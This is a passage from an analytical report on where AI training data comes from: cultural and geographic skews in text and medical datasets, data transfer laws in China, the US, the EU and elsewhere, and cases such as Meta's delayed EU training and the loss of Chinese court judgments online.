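To check the tags, Sahu and colleagues had three native speakers label 100 prompts in each of six languages, with Chinese in both simplified and traditional scripts. The speakers' agreement with one another on the type of cultural content ranged from 0.24 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Command A's agreement with the majority label was 0.61 in Hindi but only 0.11 in traditional Chinese. Agreement on whether a prompt specified a place was much higher, at 0.90 or above in five of the seven groups.

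The counts by place are therefore more reliable than the counts by type of culture. The headline percentages probably fall in between, because deciding whether a text has any cultural content is easier than choosing among seven categories. But the human checkers saw only short prompts from a single dataset, so the test offers little support for the tags on long web pages. A model with little information about a country may also miss references to it, which would lead to an undercount of the populations of most interest to the audit.

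Another limit of the audit is that all ten datasets are open. Companies also train on private material, such as examples from paid writers and conversations with users, which could have more or less cultural content. In ShareLM, a collection of real conversations that users donated, 24% of the items had cultural content, twice the share in Dolci Instruct. The audit is good evidence about what academics and smaller developers use, but applying it to the leading commercial models is closer to an informed guess.

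### More languages, more places

Sahu and colleagues tested whether adding languages adds culture, as developers often hope. They added the languages in each dataset one at a time, from the largest down. The number of places in the data kept rising, but the share of items with cultural content soon levelled off. How people had made a dataset mattered more. In the Aya Dataset, for which a large international community wrote prompts in their own languages, 68% of items had cultural content. By contrast, translating a set of mathematics problems into more languages adds no new places.

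India was the place most often tagged in the cultural content of both CulturaX and Dolci Instruct. Most of the top 50 places in CulturaX were in Asia or Europe, and Africa, South America and North America had one each. The CulturaX sample was equalized by language, which probably helped India, since each of its many written languages could supply as many documents as Russian. The Dolci Instruct sample wasn't equalized this way, so sampling can't explain India's lead there.

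The data is also skewed within languages. Among Spanish cultural items linked to a place, 32% concerned Spain and 13% Mexico, although Mexico has more than twice as many people. In Amharic, which has little text, 73% concerned Ethiopia, where the language is spoken. Spanish has plenty of text, but much less of it is about most Spanish speakers than the total suggests.

### Training with cultural markers

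Sahu and colleagues then tested their tags in training. They translated 50,000 English prompts from Dolci Instruct into 66 other languages and trained a small base model, Tiny Aya, on two versions of the resulting data. In one version, they attached the tags to the prompts and answers as markers, leaving many out at random so that the model would not depend on them. The other version had the same examples without markers.

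The markers raised accuracy from 65.4% to 73.4% on NormAd, a test of whether behaviour in a short story is acceptable in a given country. Accuracy also rose from 41.3% to 47.3% on BBQ, a test for answers that rely on stereotypes, and from 44.9% to 47.2% on GMMLU, a multilingual test of general knowledge. Mathematics scores didn't change, but scores on BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge, fell by one point.

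Selecting cultural examples worked less well. When Sahu and colleagues further trained a finished version of Tiny Aya on only the 15% of examples with cultural content, its NormAd score rose by 0.2 points and its mathematics score fell by 5.

The marker results are promising but fragile. Each comes from a single training run. The markers raised the model's NormAd score when it answered directly, but lowered it by about four points, both in English and across languages, when it reasoned step by step first. And because the markers recorded subject, task and place as well as culture, the experiment can't show which kind helped.

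The experiment doesn't test the claim in the paper's subtitle, "You Can't Align What isn't in the Data". Both versions of the model learned from the same examples, so any gain came from making better use of those examples. If anything, this suggests that some cultural failures have an easier remedy than collecting more data. Sahu and colleagues leave open whether the drop in cultural content after pretraining makes models forget what they learned earlier.

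### Patients

Medical audits usually count studies or datasets. An early and influential one covered five years of American research on diagnostic AI. Stanford HAI's *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020) reports that 71% of the studies with a known location used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and about 60% used patients only from those states. Thirty-four states supplied no patients. The review was small, with just over 70 studies according to Stanford HAI's *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data* (2020). It did not examine whether patients elsewhere were harmed.

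*Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* (Celi, Cellini and colleagues, 2022) examined where clinical AI data came from worldwide. The team identified 7,314 clinical AI papers published in 2019 and read two random samples of 300. Of the 505 papers that gave a data source, 40.8% used data from the United States and 13.7% from China. However, the American share was 48.8% in one sample and 32.7% in the other. That gap is too large to be chance, so the reviewers may have labelled papers differently. One sample also lists four datasets as North Korean that were more likely South Korean. It is credible that more than half the data came from the United States and China, but the exact shares are unreliable. Still, the American share was below half in both samples, so even in 2019 it was unsafe to assume that medical AI was trained mostly on American data.

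The balance also depends on the field. In *State of abdominal CT datasets*, Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues (2026) examined 45 public collections of abdominal scans and traced 75% of the material to North America and Europe. They also found that 51% of the cases were reused from other collections. For example, all the scans in one liver dataset came from a second dataset, which had taken a tenth of its scans from a third. A developer who combines several of these collections may gain far fewer new patients than the totals suggest.

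Audits can seem to contradict each other when they use different units. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* cites a 2025 audit in which the Global South accounts for less than 0.7% of the major medical datasets. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, also from 2025, found that 25% of 192 datasets used to test commercial eye-imaging systems came from low- and middle-income countries. Of those 48 datasets, 27 came from China and 15 from India, leaving about six for all the other countries in that group. Because these are test data, they show where the systems were checked but not whose eyes they were trained on. Counting datasets also gives one with 19 patients the same weight as one with 30,000.

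A dataset's country of origin doesn't show which of that country's people are in it. Half of the 24 public Alzheimer's datasets in *Geographic and demographic gaps in publicly available Alzheimer's disease datasets* (2026) give no information on ethnicity. In the other half, White participants often make up more than 80% of the sample. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites a review that found a similar gap in finished products. Demographic descriptions of the training data were available for fewer than 30% of authorized medical AI devices.

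### Described by outsiders

A population can be prominent in the data without having written any of it. Sahu and colleagues tagged documents by the place they were about. India accounts for 8% of the cultural content in CulturaX's English documents, second to the United States, but a column in an Indian newspaper and a British guide to the Taj Mahal would get the same tag. A model trained on the guide might never learn what Indians take for granted, because the guide covers what strikes visitors as worth explaining.

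*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) counted the country names in the captions of a collection of about 400 million images. China was the most frequent, with 1.8 million images, and the United States came third. Among images that showed a person, the United States came first. Some captions that mention China may well describe products made there, so a high count would be weak evidence of how well the images represent Chinese people.

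Counting documents by language does not show whether local people wrote them. Text that seems local may come from a single source or have no local author. Al Ghussin and colleagues found that in 34% of the combinations of language and region they studied closely, more than half the documents came from one website. In 83 combinations, all the documents came from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a content farm that publishes machine translations. Some of the Chinese text in CulturaX comes from state media.

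Even a reliable record of each author's nationality would not show which cultures the training data represents. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) argues that nationality, race and religion are poor proxies for culture, which people continually enact as they interact. Much of culture is never written down, by insiders or anyone else.

In medicine, the split between those who supply data and those who interpret it is easier to see because papers list their authors' institutions. *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention*, a 2026 review of AI for preventing the deaths of babies around birth, traced 21 datasets to Asia, seven to Africa, and six each to Europe and North America. Of the publications, 18 came from institutions in Europe, 14 from North America, 12 from Asia and one from Africa. In an audit of the datasets alone, Africa would rank slightly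 ahead of Europe, but it was mostly researchers outside Africa who decided what to predict from the African records and which errors mattered.

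## What data localization and transfer laws keep out of training

By 2024, 172 countries and autonomous regions had laws that restricted or complicated sending personal data abroad, according to a count cited in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026). These laws cover training data only when it contains information about identifiable people. A smaller set of rules targets genomes, health records and other data that a government considers strategically sensitive, and some of these rules apply even to data with the names removed.

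### Four grades of restriction

The mildest kind of localization rule requires a copy of the data to stay in the country but lets other copies leave. China has such a rule for genetic data. According to China Briefing's *China's Human Genetic Resources Regulation* (2023), a guide for foreign companies, a Chinese institution that shares this data with foreigners generally has to give the authorities a backup. This doesn't reduce the data available to a foreign developer.

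Conditional transfer rules let data leave the country once the exporter meets certain requirements, such as signing a contract or getting people's consent or a regulator's approval. How much data they keep out of training depends on the requirement. A standard contract may take a few days of a lawyer's time, while case-by-case approval can amount to a ban if the regulator rarely grants it.

A local-processing rule requires data to be processed inside the country. A foreign developer may be able to train a model on a computer there and take the model home without the records. This favours developers who can afford local staff and hardware.

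Outright bans on data transfers, which leave no terms to negotiate, tend to target particular recipients. The United States, for example, forbids the sale of large sets of health records to buyers in China but permits it to buyers in Japan who agree not to pass the records on to China.

Kässi and Lehdonvirta grade countries more finely, from 0 (no rules on transfers) to 6 (a regulator must approve every transfer). The United States gets 0, India 1, Nigeria 3, the European Union 4, Russia 5, and China and Egypt 6. These grades cover only general privacy laws, so the US grade does not reflect the ban just mentioned. China's 6 also seems inconsistent with its current rules, which allow many transfers under a standard contract and exempt others altogether.

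### China

The *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (translated by Georgetown University's CSET, 2026) is one of three statutes at the core of Chinese data law. It requires operators of critical infrastructure, in fields such as finance, energy and telecommunications, to store the personal information and "important data" they gather in mainland China on servers there. They may send this data abroad only if their business truly requires it, and only after a security assessment.

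China's Data Security Law requires regions and ministries to draw up catalogues of important data according to the harm that a leak or misuse could do, as translated in DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). According to China Justice Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of China(2021)* (2021), anyone exporting personal data must get each person's separate consent and must also pass a government security assessment, obtain a certificate or sign the government's standard contract with the recipient.

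The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator, loosened these requirements in 2024. *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (translated by Hao, 2024) lets most companies send abroad the ordinary personal data of up to 100,000 people a year without any of the three procedures. Companies need a contract or certificate for between 100,000 and 1 million people, and a security assessment for more than that. The limits are much lower for sensitive data, which includes health, biometrics, finances, location, religious belief and anything about children under 14.

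In 2024, Beijing raised the limits on sensitive AI training data for companies in its free-trade zone, as Geopolitechs describes, and in May 2026 it extended the scheme to the whole city. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Negative List for Cross-Border Data Transfers* (2025 edition) gives the details. A negative list names the data that still needs one of the three procedures before it can leave the country. Other data in the listed sectors can leave without them.

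| People whose sensitive data leaves in a year | National rule | Beijing: audio or images for AI training | Beijing: text for AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | Contract or certificate | No procedure | No procedure |
| 10,000 to 50,000 | Security assessment | Contract or certificate | Contract or certificate |
| 50,000 to 100,000 | Security assessment | Security assessment | Contract or certificate |
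| Over 100,000 | Security assessment | Security assessment | Security assessment |

The audio category includes recordings labelled by the speaker's province, ethnicity and sex, roughly what a foreign developer would need to improve a speech model for regional accents or minority languages. A Beijing company could send recordings of 49,000 people abroad under a standard contract. That could be plenty of data for adapting or testing an existing model, though perhaps too little for training one from scratch.

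These allowances don't extend to important data. In Beijing's AI category, that includes source code, base model data and any text, audio or images whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. A cautious company could decide that almost any data fits that description. But under the national rules, companies needn't treat data as important unless the authorities have notified them or published a notice that it is. Even so, U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission staff find in the 2026 report on China's data economy that firms remain unsure what they may transfer.

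Health data faces tighter limits. For drug and device makers, Beijing's list treats the medical records, scans, pathology results or blood tests of 100,000 or more people as important data. It also covers the results of mining large databases of patient records, which could plausibly include a trained model. If regulators read it that way, a foreign company that trained a diagnostic model inside Beijing might still need permission to take the model out of China. The list also includes statistics on the number of hospital beds and health workers. A model could be good at reading X-rays without these statistics, but it would know less about what care is available to the patient.

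China has separate rules for genetic data. The State Council's *Regulations on the Administration of Human Genetic Resources* (2024) bar foreign organizations, and institutions they control, from collecting or keeping Chinese genetic material in China or sending it abroad. They have to work through a Chinese partner. According to China Briefing, sharing the genomes or exomes (the protein-coding parts of genomes) of more than 500 people with a foreign party requires a security review. However, the implementing rules exclude clinical records, scans and protein data, so a foreign developer of radiology software faces only the ordinary transfer rules.

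Chinese developers can generally train on all of this, but the genetic rules count a company as foreign if foreigners control it. China Briefing says this explicitly includes variable interest entities, a contractual structure that many Chinese internet companies have used to raise money abroad. Some of the Chinese companies best equipped to train large models may therefore face the same restrictions on genomes as American companies.

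For other data, the state is trying to increase the domestic supply. The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), and commits the state to building up training data. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission staff report that Chinese local and provincial governments had published 478,205 open datasets by 2025, more than any other country. Some of their websites are open only to users with a China-based account. But the quality is poor. In 2023, 85% of the data on open government platforms was incomplete, and companies still hold back much of their best data. As a result, Chinese developers can legally use more of their compatriots' data than they can obtain in practice.

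Under China's 2024 provisions, a company can bring foreigners' personal data to China for processing and send it out again without any of the three procedures, as long as it adds no Chinese personal or important data. This makes China a more convenient place to process the world's data, while restrictions remain on China's own. As a result, health and company records flow mostly one way, into China, although other countries' laws limit that flow.

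Regulators do enforce the rules. Cory describes a September 2025 case in which they penalized the fashion house Dior for sending customers' personal information to its French parent without approval. A foreign hospital group or device maker would probably take notice, though a single case doesn't show how often companies comply.

### The United States

America's main restriction is the Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive personal data, in force since April 2025. It applies to six "countries of concern": China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Its thresholds are far lower than China's, starting at more than 100 people for genomes, 1,000 for biometric identifiers such as face scans, and 10,000 for health or financial records. The rule also covers anonymized and encrypted data, whereas China's privacy law excludes anonymized information.

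The rule bans Americans from selling or licensing such data to these countries or to companies they control. It also bans almost any deal that gives those countries or companies access to bulk genomes. It permits some employment, investment and supplier agreements if the parties follow security requirements. American developers and those in most other countries can still train on the data.

In one of the rule's examples, a developer trains a chatbot on Americans' health records, and the chatbot can reproduce them when prompted. Knowingly licensing that chatbot to the developer's Chinese parent company counts as a prohibited sale of the records. An export ban can therefore cover a model even if the dataset never leaves the country. Whether it does depends on how much of the data the model can repeat, which is hard for a developer to determine in advance.

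Since April 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, has also barred institutions in the six countries from its controlled-access data repositories. These hold genomes and linked health information that researchers elsewhere can apply to use. Patients in the six countries are the most likely to lose out. Americans rarely depend on Chinese medical software, but a Chinese model for a rare disease might have been better if trained on American cases.

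The American rule would not ordinarily stop the sales of training data to Chinese labs that Dagher described, because a set of programming problems solved by experts contains no personal medical or financial records. China and the United States now each restrict the flow of genomes and health records to the other, but much of the data that improves chatbots can still move between them.

### The European Union

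The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers all personal data. It lets data go freely to countries whose protection the European Commission has judged adequate. For transfers to other countries, the exporter normally has to sign standard clauses or adopt other safeguards, and must check that the destination's laws don't defeat them. Occasional transfers can rely on consent or a few other exceptions. A foreign developer can receive European training data under any of these arrangements, but both the exporter and the developer also need a lawful basis for using the data.

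The easiest way to transfer personal data from the EU to the United States is under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which the Commission approved in July 2023. It covers only American companies that have signed up to its principles. The EU's Court of Justice had struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, mainly because of American surveillance. In September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the new framework by Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, who then appealed to the Court of Justice. The framework remains in force during the appeal. If the Court of Justice struck it down, companies would have to rely on contracts, as they did after 2020.

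The GDPR makes the flow of data out of Europe slower and more expensive but doesn't stop it. For consumer services, the flow is still largely one-way, with Europeans' data going to American companies and finished models coming back.

A separate regulation for health records, the European Health Data Space, entered into force in March 2025. It will require hospitals and other holders, mostly from March 2029, to make many kinds of records available for approved purposes, including training and testing algorithms. Patients can opt out. Users will work on the records inside a secure computing environment and may take out only results that don't identify anyone. This is a form of local processing, and it will make records easier for many developers to access than they are now. There will likely be disputes over whether a large trained model counts as a result that identifies no one, for the same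 reason as in the American chatbot example.

The regulation also lets countries outside the EU join its network for sharing health data if they give European users access to their own records on equivalent terms. Most transfer laws require only that a foreign recipient protect the data, so this reciprocity requirement is one of the few rules aimed directly at one-way flow.

### Nigeria and Egypt

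Nigeria, a lower-middle-income country with more than 200 million people, has a transfer law somewhat looser than Europe's. Kässi and Lehdonvirta describe this type of law as one in which a public authority certifies which destinations protect data adequately, and data can go elsewhere with standard contracts, binding company rules or consent. An American company could probably get scans lawfully from a hospital in Lagos if the hospital agreed and handled patients' consent carefully.

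The law is therefore a poor explanation for the scarcity of Nigerian medical data in AI training. More likely causes are paper records, hospitals without staff to prepare a dataset, and developers who haven't asked for the data. If a foreign company does collect the scans, a rule of this kind doesn't require it to build a product that works in Nigerian hospitals or to sell it at a price they can afford. The company could take the data and provide nothing useful in return without breaking any transfer rule.

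Kässi and Lehdonvirta put Egypt's data transfer law in the same grade as China's, with a regulator approving each transfer. China can restrict data exports and still have dozens of companies able to train on the data at home. Egypt has far fewer such companies, so an equally strict law there would leave more data unused and more Egyptians dependent on systems trained on other people's data.

### What the laws usually miss

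Transfer laws have little effect on public web text. They mostly regulate exporters who send data abroad, and a crawler in California can fetch a public page without anyone in the other country sending it. The EU's Court of Justice considered a related question in 2003, in the case of Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about colleagues on a web page. It held that posting the details was not a transfer to a foreign country, even though people there could read them.

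Other parts of the privacy laws can still apply. China's law covers foreign companies that offer services to people in China or analyse their behaviour, but it lets companies make reasonable use of personal information that people have made public, unless those people object or the use could significantly affect them. The GDPR has no general exemption for public posts. The dispute that led Meta to pause AI training on Europeans' posts in 2024 was mainly about its legal grounds for using them rather than sending them to America. The American rule excludes information that is already widely available to the public.

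Transfer laws therefore can't account for most of the language gaps in web collections. Chinese is a harder case, since its share of Common Crawl is much smaller than its estimated share of the web. China's Cybersecurity Law may well contribute to that gap, but through a different article, which requires websites to delete prohibited content that users post. Closed apps and technical barriers to foreign crawlers probably explain more of the gap than any rule on data exports.

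Data localization and transfer laws most affect records that were never public, such as medical scans, genomes, bank transactions and factory data. These laws hardly affected the chatbots of 2023, but they could matter more now that developers have already trained on most of the open web, especially for medical and industrial systems.

### Arguments for and against localization

The privacy argument for these laws is that people can rarely enforce their rights over their data once it goes abroad. A patient in Lyon can complain to the French regulator about a French hospital, but has little hope of pursuing a data broker on another continent. This strongly supports conditions on transfers, which can bind the recipient to the law of the patient's country. It gives less support to requiring local storage, because a badly secured server can expose data in any country.

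Local storage also makes data easier for local police to obtain. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in the country to foreign courts or police without official approval, but requires them to cooperate with Chinese security agencies, which must follow their own approval procedures. Cory objects that no independent court reviews the agencies' access and no transparency rule would make it public. Yves Moreau, a geneticist at the University of Leuven, made a similar complaint about an early draft of China's genetic rules. In Axios' *China makes genetic data a national resource*, he said that they protected citizens' data but with a "huge exception for the state". Keeping data in the country could be more dangerous for members of a persecuted minority than storing it abroad.

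Governments also restrict transfers to keep data from foreign intelligence services. The concern is reasonable for genomes, soldiers' locations or officials' finances, which a hostile state could use for blackmail or targeting. But the restrictions tend to spread to harmless data, because officials are more likely to suffer for releasing a harmful dataset than for blocking a harmless one. Beijing's hospital-bed statistics seem to be an example.

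A third argument for restrictions is that they give a country bargaining power. If its records are useful for training, it could trade access for money, computing power or a model that works for its people. *Securing Access to Foreign Data Flows for AI* (2025), a paper from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, urges American trade negotiators to license allies' data for American developers, on an exclusive basis where possible. That supports the case for restrictions, because a country can't license data that it already gives away. But an exclusive deal would also create a one-way flow by contract, and it could shut out developers in other countries who might have served that country's people better.

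The terms a country can get for its data depend on how hard the data is to replace. Records of a disease found mainly in one region have few substitutes, so a developer of drugs for that disease would have to negotiate. But if a small language community demanded payment, a chatbot company could leave the language out. Unless countries negotiate together, many of the people whom current models serve worst therefore have the least bargaining power.

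Kässi and Lehdonvirta also cite earlier studies in which privacy laws such as the GDPR raised the cost of processing data and led firms to do less of it, and others in which losing access to foreign information reduced innovation. Large companies can spread legal costs over many customers, but a university team that wants to test a cancer model in ten countries may drop the countries with the most paperwork. The model then lacks the external validation that would show whether it works for patients there. Federated training, which sends the model to the data, might avoid some of this loss, but it needs working computers and staff at each site.

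Exclusion does less harm where domestic developers can use the data instead. Supporters of localization often argue that restrictions help create such developers by bringing first data processing and then an industry into the country.

### Do the laws bring in data centres?

Kässi and Lehdonvirta tested the first part of that argument by counting new data centres in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. Of these countries, 71 adopted a transfer law at least as strict as the GDPR. The study looked at what happened after each country first did so, compared with countries that had not yet adopted such a law or never did.

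On average, a stricter law was followed by 0.68 more data centres per country per year, about a fifth more than before. The average is of little use to policymakers because its standard error was 0.97, making the data consistent with a range from about one fewer data centre a year to two or three more.

The effect was clearest in countries whose economies lean towards consumer-facing industries, which handle a lot of personal data. They gained about 1.3 data centres a year, a rise of a third. Countries with larger economies gained about one, though that estimate was less certain. Countries with smaller economies, most of which had hardly any data centres to begin with, gained 0.005 (standard error 0.04), which is effectively zero.

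The result for consumer-facing economies is plausible. Data-centre openings had followed similar trends in both groups of countries before the laws changed. Cryptocurrency-mining facilities, which don't depend on personal data, showed no response, so a general construction boom is an unlikely explanation. The effect also seemed larger where electricity was cheap. But the result only just passes the usual test of statistical significance, and it is one of several subgroups that Kässi and Lehdonvirta examined, so chance could account for it more easily than the test suggests. They also checked for data centres moving between countries only within regions, so they would have missed a shift from America to Europe.

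The study gives small economies little reason to expect that a strict law will attract investment, but it is less informative about Nigeria or Egypt. Kässi and Lehdonvirta divided countries by total GDP, which would put both countries in the upper half despite their low incomes per person. The data also comes mainly from companies that publish financial reports, so it may miss smaller local facilities.

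A new data centre is weak evidence of a local AI industry, because it might host banking apps or store video, and a foreign company might own it. Kässi and Lehdonvirta did not measure whether the laws changed the make-up of anyone's training data, which is the first step in the argument that the barriers cause harm. A researcher could come closer by comparing the medical or speech datasets that Beijing companies sent abroad before and after May 2026 with those from cities whose rules stayed the same. The foreign developers would still have to disclose whether they had trained on the data.

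## Cases where a population's data was withheld or released

A sudden change in access to a population's data can serve as a natural experiment, in which an event outside the researchers' control affects one group but not a similar one. Laws that have been in force for years are less useful because they give researchers little to compare.

### Meta and Europe

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU, that it planned to train its language models on public Facebook and Instagram content from adults in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. That June, Fratta (2024), a privacy policy director at Meta, argued in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* that without Europeans' public posts and comments the models would not accurately understand the region's languages, cultures or trending topics.

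Four days later, Meta postponed the training at the commission's request. In an update to Fratta's post, the company said it would hold back its assistant, Meta AI, because without local information it could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience". According to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*, the assistant was then available in the United States and 13 other countries.

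The pause had one feature of a good natural experiment, which is that the regulators acted over privacy, not over how well the models performed in Danish or Greek. But it withheld only some of Europeans' data. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) notes in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that Meta had already trained on public web pages and licensed material. A comparison could therefore show only what the posts add to a lot of other text.

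Meta launched its assistant in the EU in March 2025, before training on the withheld posts. A month later, *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (Meta, 2025) described the launch as successful and announced that the training would now go ahead, so that Meta's models could learn dialects, local knowledge and each country's humour. The announcement includes no test scores to show whether Europeans were using a second-rate assistant that spring or the missing posts mattered less than Meta had claimed.

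The privacy group noyb, which had complained to 11 national regulators about the original plan, demanded in May 2025 that Meta ask users for consent. It argued that if only 10% of them agreed, their posts would be enough for a model to learn the EU's languages. This is plausible for grammar and vocabulary, since each extra record tends to add less than the last, but it is less convincing for local knowledge. If nobody in a Slovenian village's Facebook group opts in, the model learns nothing about the village from that group, even if its Slovenian is good.

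noyb also pointed out that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had built better models with no access to social media data. Those companies differ from Meta in many other ways, so the comparison suggests that a good model doesn't need such posts, but not that the posts add nothing. Meta, for its part, says that OpenAI and Google had already trained on Europeans' data.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission did not stop Meta's revised plan. Its *DPC statement on Meta AI* (May 21, 2025) listed improvements such as longer notice, an easier objection form and filters on the data. The commission also required Meta to report by October 2025 on how well its safeguards were working. The statement mentions no requirement to show that the models had become better at European languages.

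Two days later the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused an injunction sought by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer group. The court had to decide, among other things, whether Meta needed the data, because the GDPR requires a company that trains without consent to show that the processing is necessary. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that Meta persuaded the judges that alternatives such as synthetic data would not work as well. Freshfields' more enthusiastic account, *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (2025), adds that the judges considered broad European datasets essential for culturally and linguistically relevant AI.

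The Cologne ruling is weak evidence about how the models behave. Digital Policy Alert's *Cologne Higher Regional Court issued a decision* says the judges made only a preliminary review in an expedited proceeding, and neither law firm mentions a measurement of a model trained without the posts. Heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that Germany's federal data protection commissioner called the decision "unbelievable".

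Meta began training on May 27, 2025, using public posts, comments, photos, videos and captions, including old ones. A legal dispute had kept some data out of training for about a year. None of these statements from Meta, the regulators, noyb and the law firms includes a before-and-after test of Meta's models on European languages or culture, so it is unknown whether answers in Slovenian, for example, got worse during the delay or improved afterward.

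### China's shrinking web

The best-known figures on the decline of the Chinese web come from Li Yuan's New York Times column *As China's Internet Disappears, 'We Lose Parts of Our Collective Memory'* (2024). Citing W3Techs, Li reported that Chinese-language sites had fallen from 4.3% of the world's websites in 2013 to 1.3%. Li also reported that the number of websites in China had fallen, from 5.3 million in 2017 to 3.9 million in 2023 according to extracts in *The "Accelerating Collapse" of a country Internet*. The column described this as a drop of more than a third, but those figures give a drop of about a quarter.

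The share has barely moved since. W3Techs' *Usage of Chinese broken down by advertising networks* (2025) puts it at 1.1%, and Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, gives 1.3% again. Stan makes the common mistake of calling this the Chinese share of web content, when W3Techs counts websites regardless of their size.

Suppose the web has 1,000 sites, 43 of them in Chinese, and every site has 100 pages. Chinese has 4.3% of both sites and pages. Ten years later, only 13 of the 1,000 sites are in Chinese, but each has grown to 1,000 pages while the others have stayed the same size. The Chinese share of sites has fallen to 1.3%, but its share of pages has risen to 11.6%. The real web may not have changed like this, but W3Techs' figures are consistent with it.

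Wenxuecity (2024), a Chinese-language site, also reports that W3Techs usually records only one main language for each site, so a multilingual company's Chinese pages may not count. It adds that a few English words on a Chinese home page can lead W3Techs to classify the whole site as English. Daniel Pimienta, who produced OBDILCI's much higher estimate, finds that the Chinese share of web content has been growing. Pimienta infers this partly from the number of internet users and their traffic, and no other team has confirmed this growth.

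Table.Media's *AI* (2024) puts the Chinese share of Common Crawl at 5.2%, four times the share of websites that are in Chinese. A researcher could check whether the supply of Chinese text has shrunk by running the same language detector on Common Crawl's archives from each year since 2013. They would need to measure the amount of Chinese text as well as its share, because the share could fall just because other languages were growing faster.

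The blogger He Jiayan also found evidence that old Chinese web pages have disappeared. He searched for early pages about well-known people such as Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, and found almost nothing, according to the China Media Project. Censorship may be one cause, but he also blamed companies that closed old platforms because they had no commercial reason to keep them running. An empty search result can also mean that a search engine has stopped listing a page that still exists.

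Web pages disappear everywhere, so finding out whether China's losses are unusual requires a comparison group. Wenxuecity cites a Pew Research Center study that sampled nearly a million pages from Common Crawl's archives and found that 38% of those from 2013 were gone ten years later. A similar study could compare Chinese pages with others. Because Common Crawl keeps copies, a page deleted in 2020 may still be in a model's training data in 2026. Developers probably lose more data when people stop making web pages and post on WeChat or Douyin instead, since those platforms don't share their data with outside developers.

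### Court judgments that went offline

From 2014, China's Supreme People's Court required courts across the country to post their judgments on a public website, China Judgments Online. In 2021, it began to restrict what they could post.

According to Hot Air's *Vanishing Archives, Faltering Algorithms*, an extract from an essay on Chinese AI, the number of Chinese court judgments published online fell from 23 million in 2020 to 3 million in 2023. The highest court's own count, translated in Pekingnology's *China's highest court defends restricting online publication of effective judgments* (2023), shows a smaller drop. He Haibo, a law professor at Tsinghua University, gave a third set of numbers in Pekingnology's *Tsinghua law professors call for renewing open access to China's court judgments* (2023).

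| Judgments published (millions) | Supreme People's Court | He Haibo | Hot Air's extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 19.2 | up to 23 | 23 |
| 2021 | 14.9 | 16.7 | – |
| 2022 | 10.4 | 8.9 | – |
| 2023 | 5.1 (to December 22) | – | 3 |

The counts may differ because some use the date of upload and others use the date of the judgment. The fall was 73% by the court's figures and 87% by the essay's. Both declines are large, but the 3 million figure has no traceable source.

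The totals also don't show which cases disappeared. He Haibo found that courts concluded more than 670,000 administrative cases in 2022, mostly disputes between citizens and the government, and published 854 of them. That year's archive could give a legal chatbot plenty of loan disputes to train on but almost nothing about how people fare when they sue an official.

*Missing Cases in China's Courts* (Wu and Yang, 2026) describes a way to estimate how many cases are missing even where courts publish no totals. Each division of a court numbers its cases in order. If k judgments are online and their highest case number is m, the estimated total is m + m/k − 1. With nine judgments online and a highest number of 90, that gives 99 cases, so about 9% are public. Checked against 110 real totals, the estimates had a median error of 4.1% for criminal cases and 9.5% for civil and administrative ones.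 The formula assumes that the published cases are a random draw, so it could miss cases if a court stopped publishing late in the year.

Wu and Yang find that public access to judgments is more limited in western regions such as Xinjiang and Tibet than along much of the coast. They also report a partial recovery since 2024. The site held 143 million judgments in December 2023 and more than 166 million in July 2026, a net gain of about 9 million a year, which is well above the 2023 rate but less than half the 2020 rate.

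AI was one of the reasons for the restrictions. The Supreme People's Court complained that companies had crawled the archive and turned it into legal search tools and AI products without proper controls. It also raised privacy concerns, citing workers whom employers kept rejecting because their old labour disputes were online. Full collections of new judgments now go to an internal database that only court staff can use. Chinese developers outside the courts have therefore lost access along with foreign ones, so a Chinese plaintiff can't avoid the gap in the data by switching to a domestic chatbot.

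Researchers have measured in detail how the archive changed, but their measurements don't show how the change affected AI systems. The essay in Hot Air predicts that poor data will limit how good Chinese AI can get. So far Chinese models perform nearly as well as more expensive American ones, according to Pierson and Wang in *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows*. But a model can perform well in general and still lack information about what happens in a Xinjiang courtroom, which ordinary benchmarks don't test.

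### Chinese datasets for foreign models

"China Wants Its Data to Power the World's A.I." (Pierson and Wang, New York Times, August 2026) is mainly about data flowing out of China. China's National Data Administration plans to build high-quality datasets in more than two dozen fields by the end of 2028 and to share data worldwide. Jiang (2026), in *The world faces an AI data crunch*, links the plan to a wider strategy of using AI across Chinese industry. In July 2026, China also promised data to developing countries that want to build their own AI systems.

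The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has released WanJuan, a data collection that is free to download and covers subjects from sport to law and current events. Its makers designed it to fit "mainstream Chinese values". It is available in Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese.

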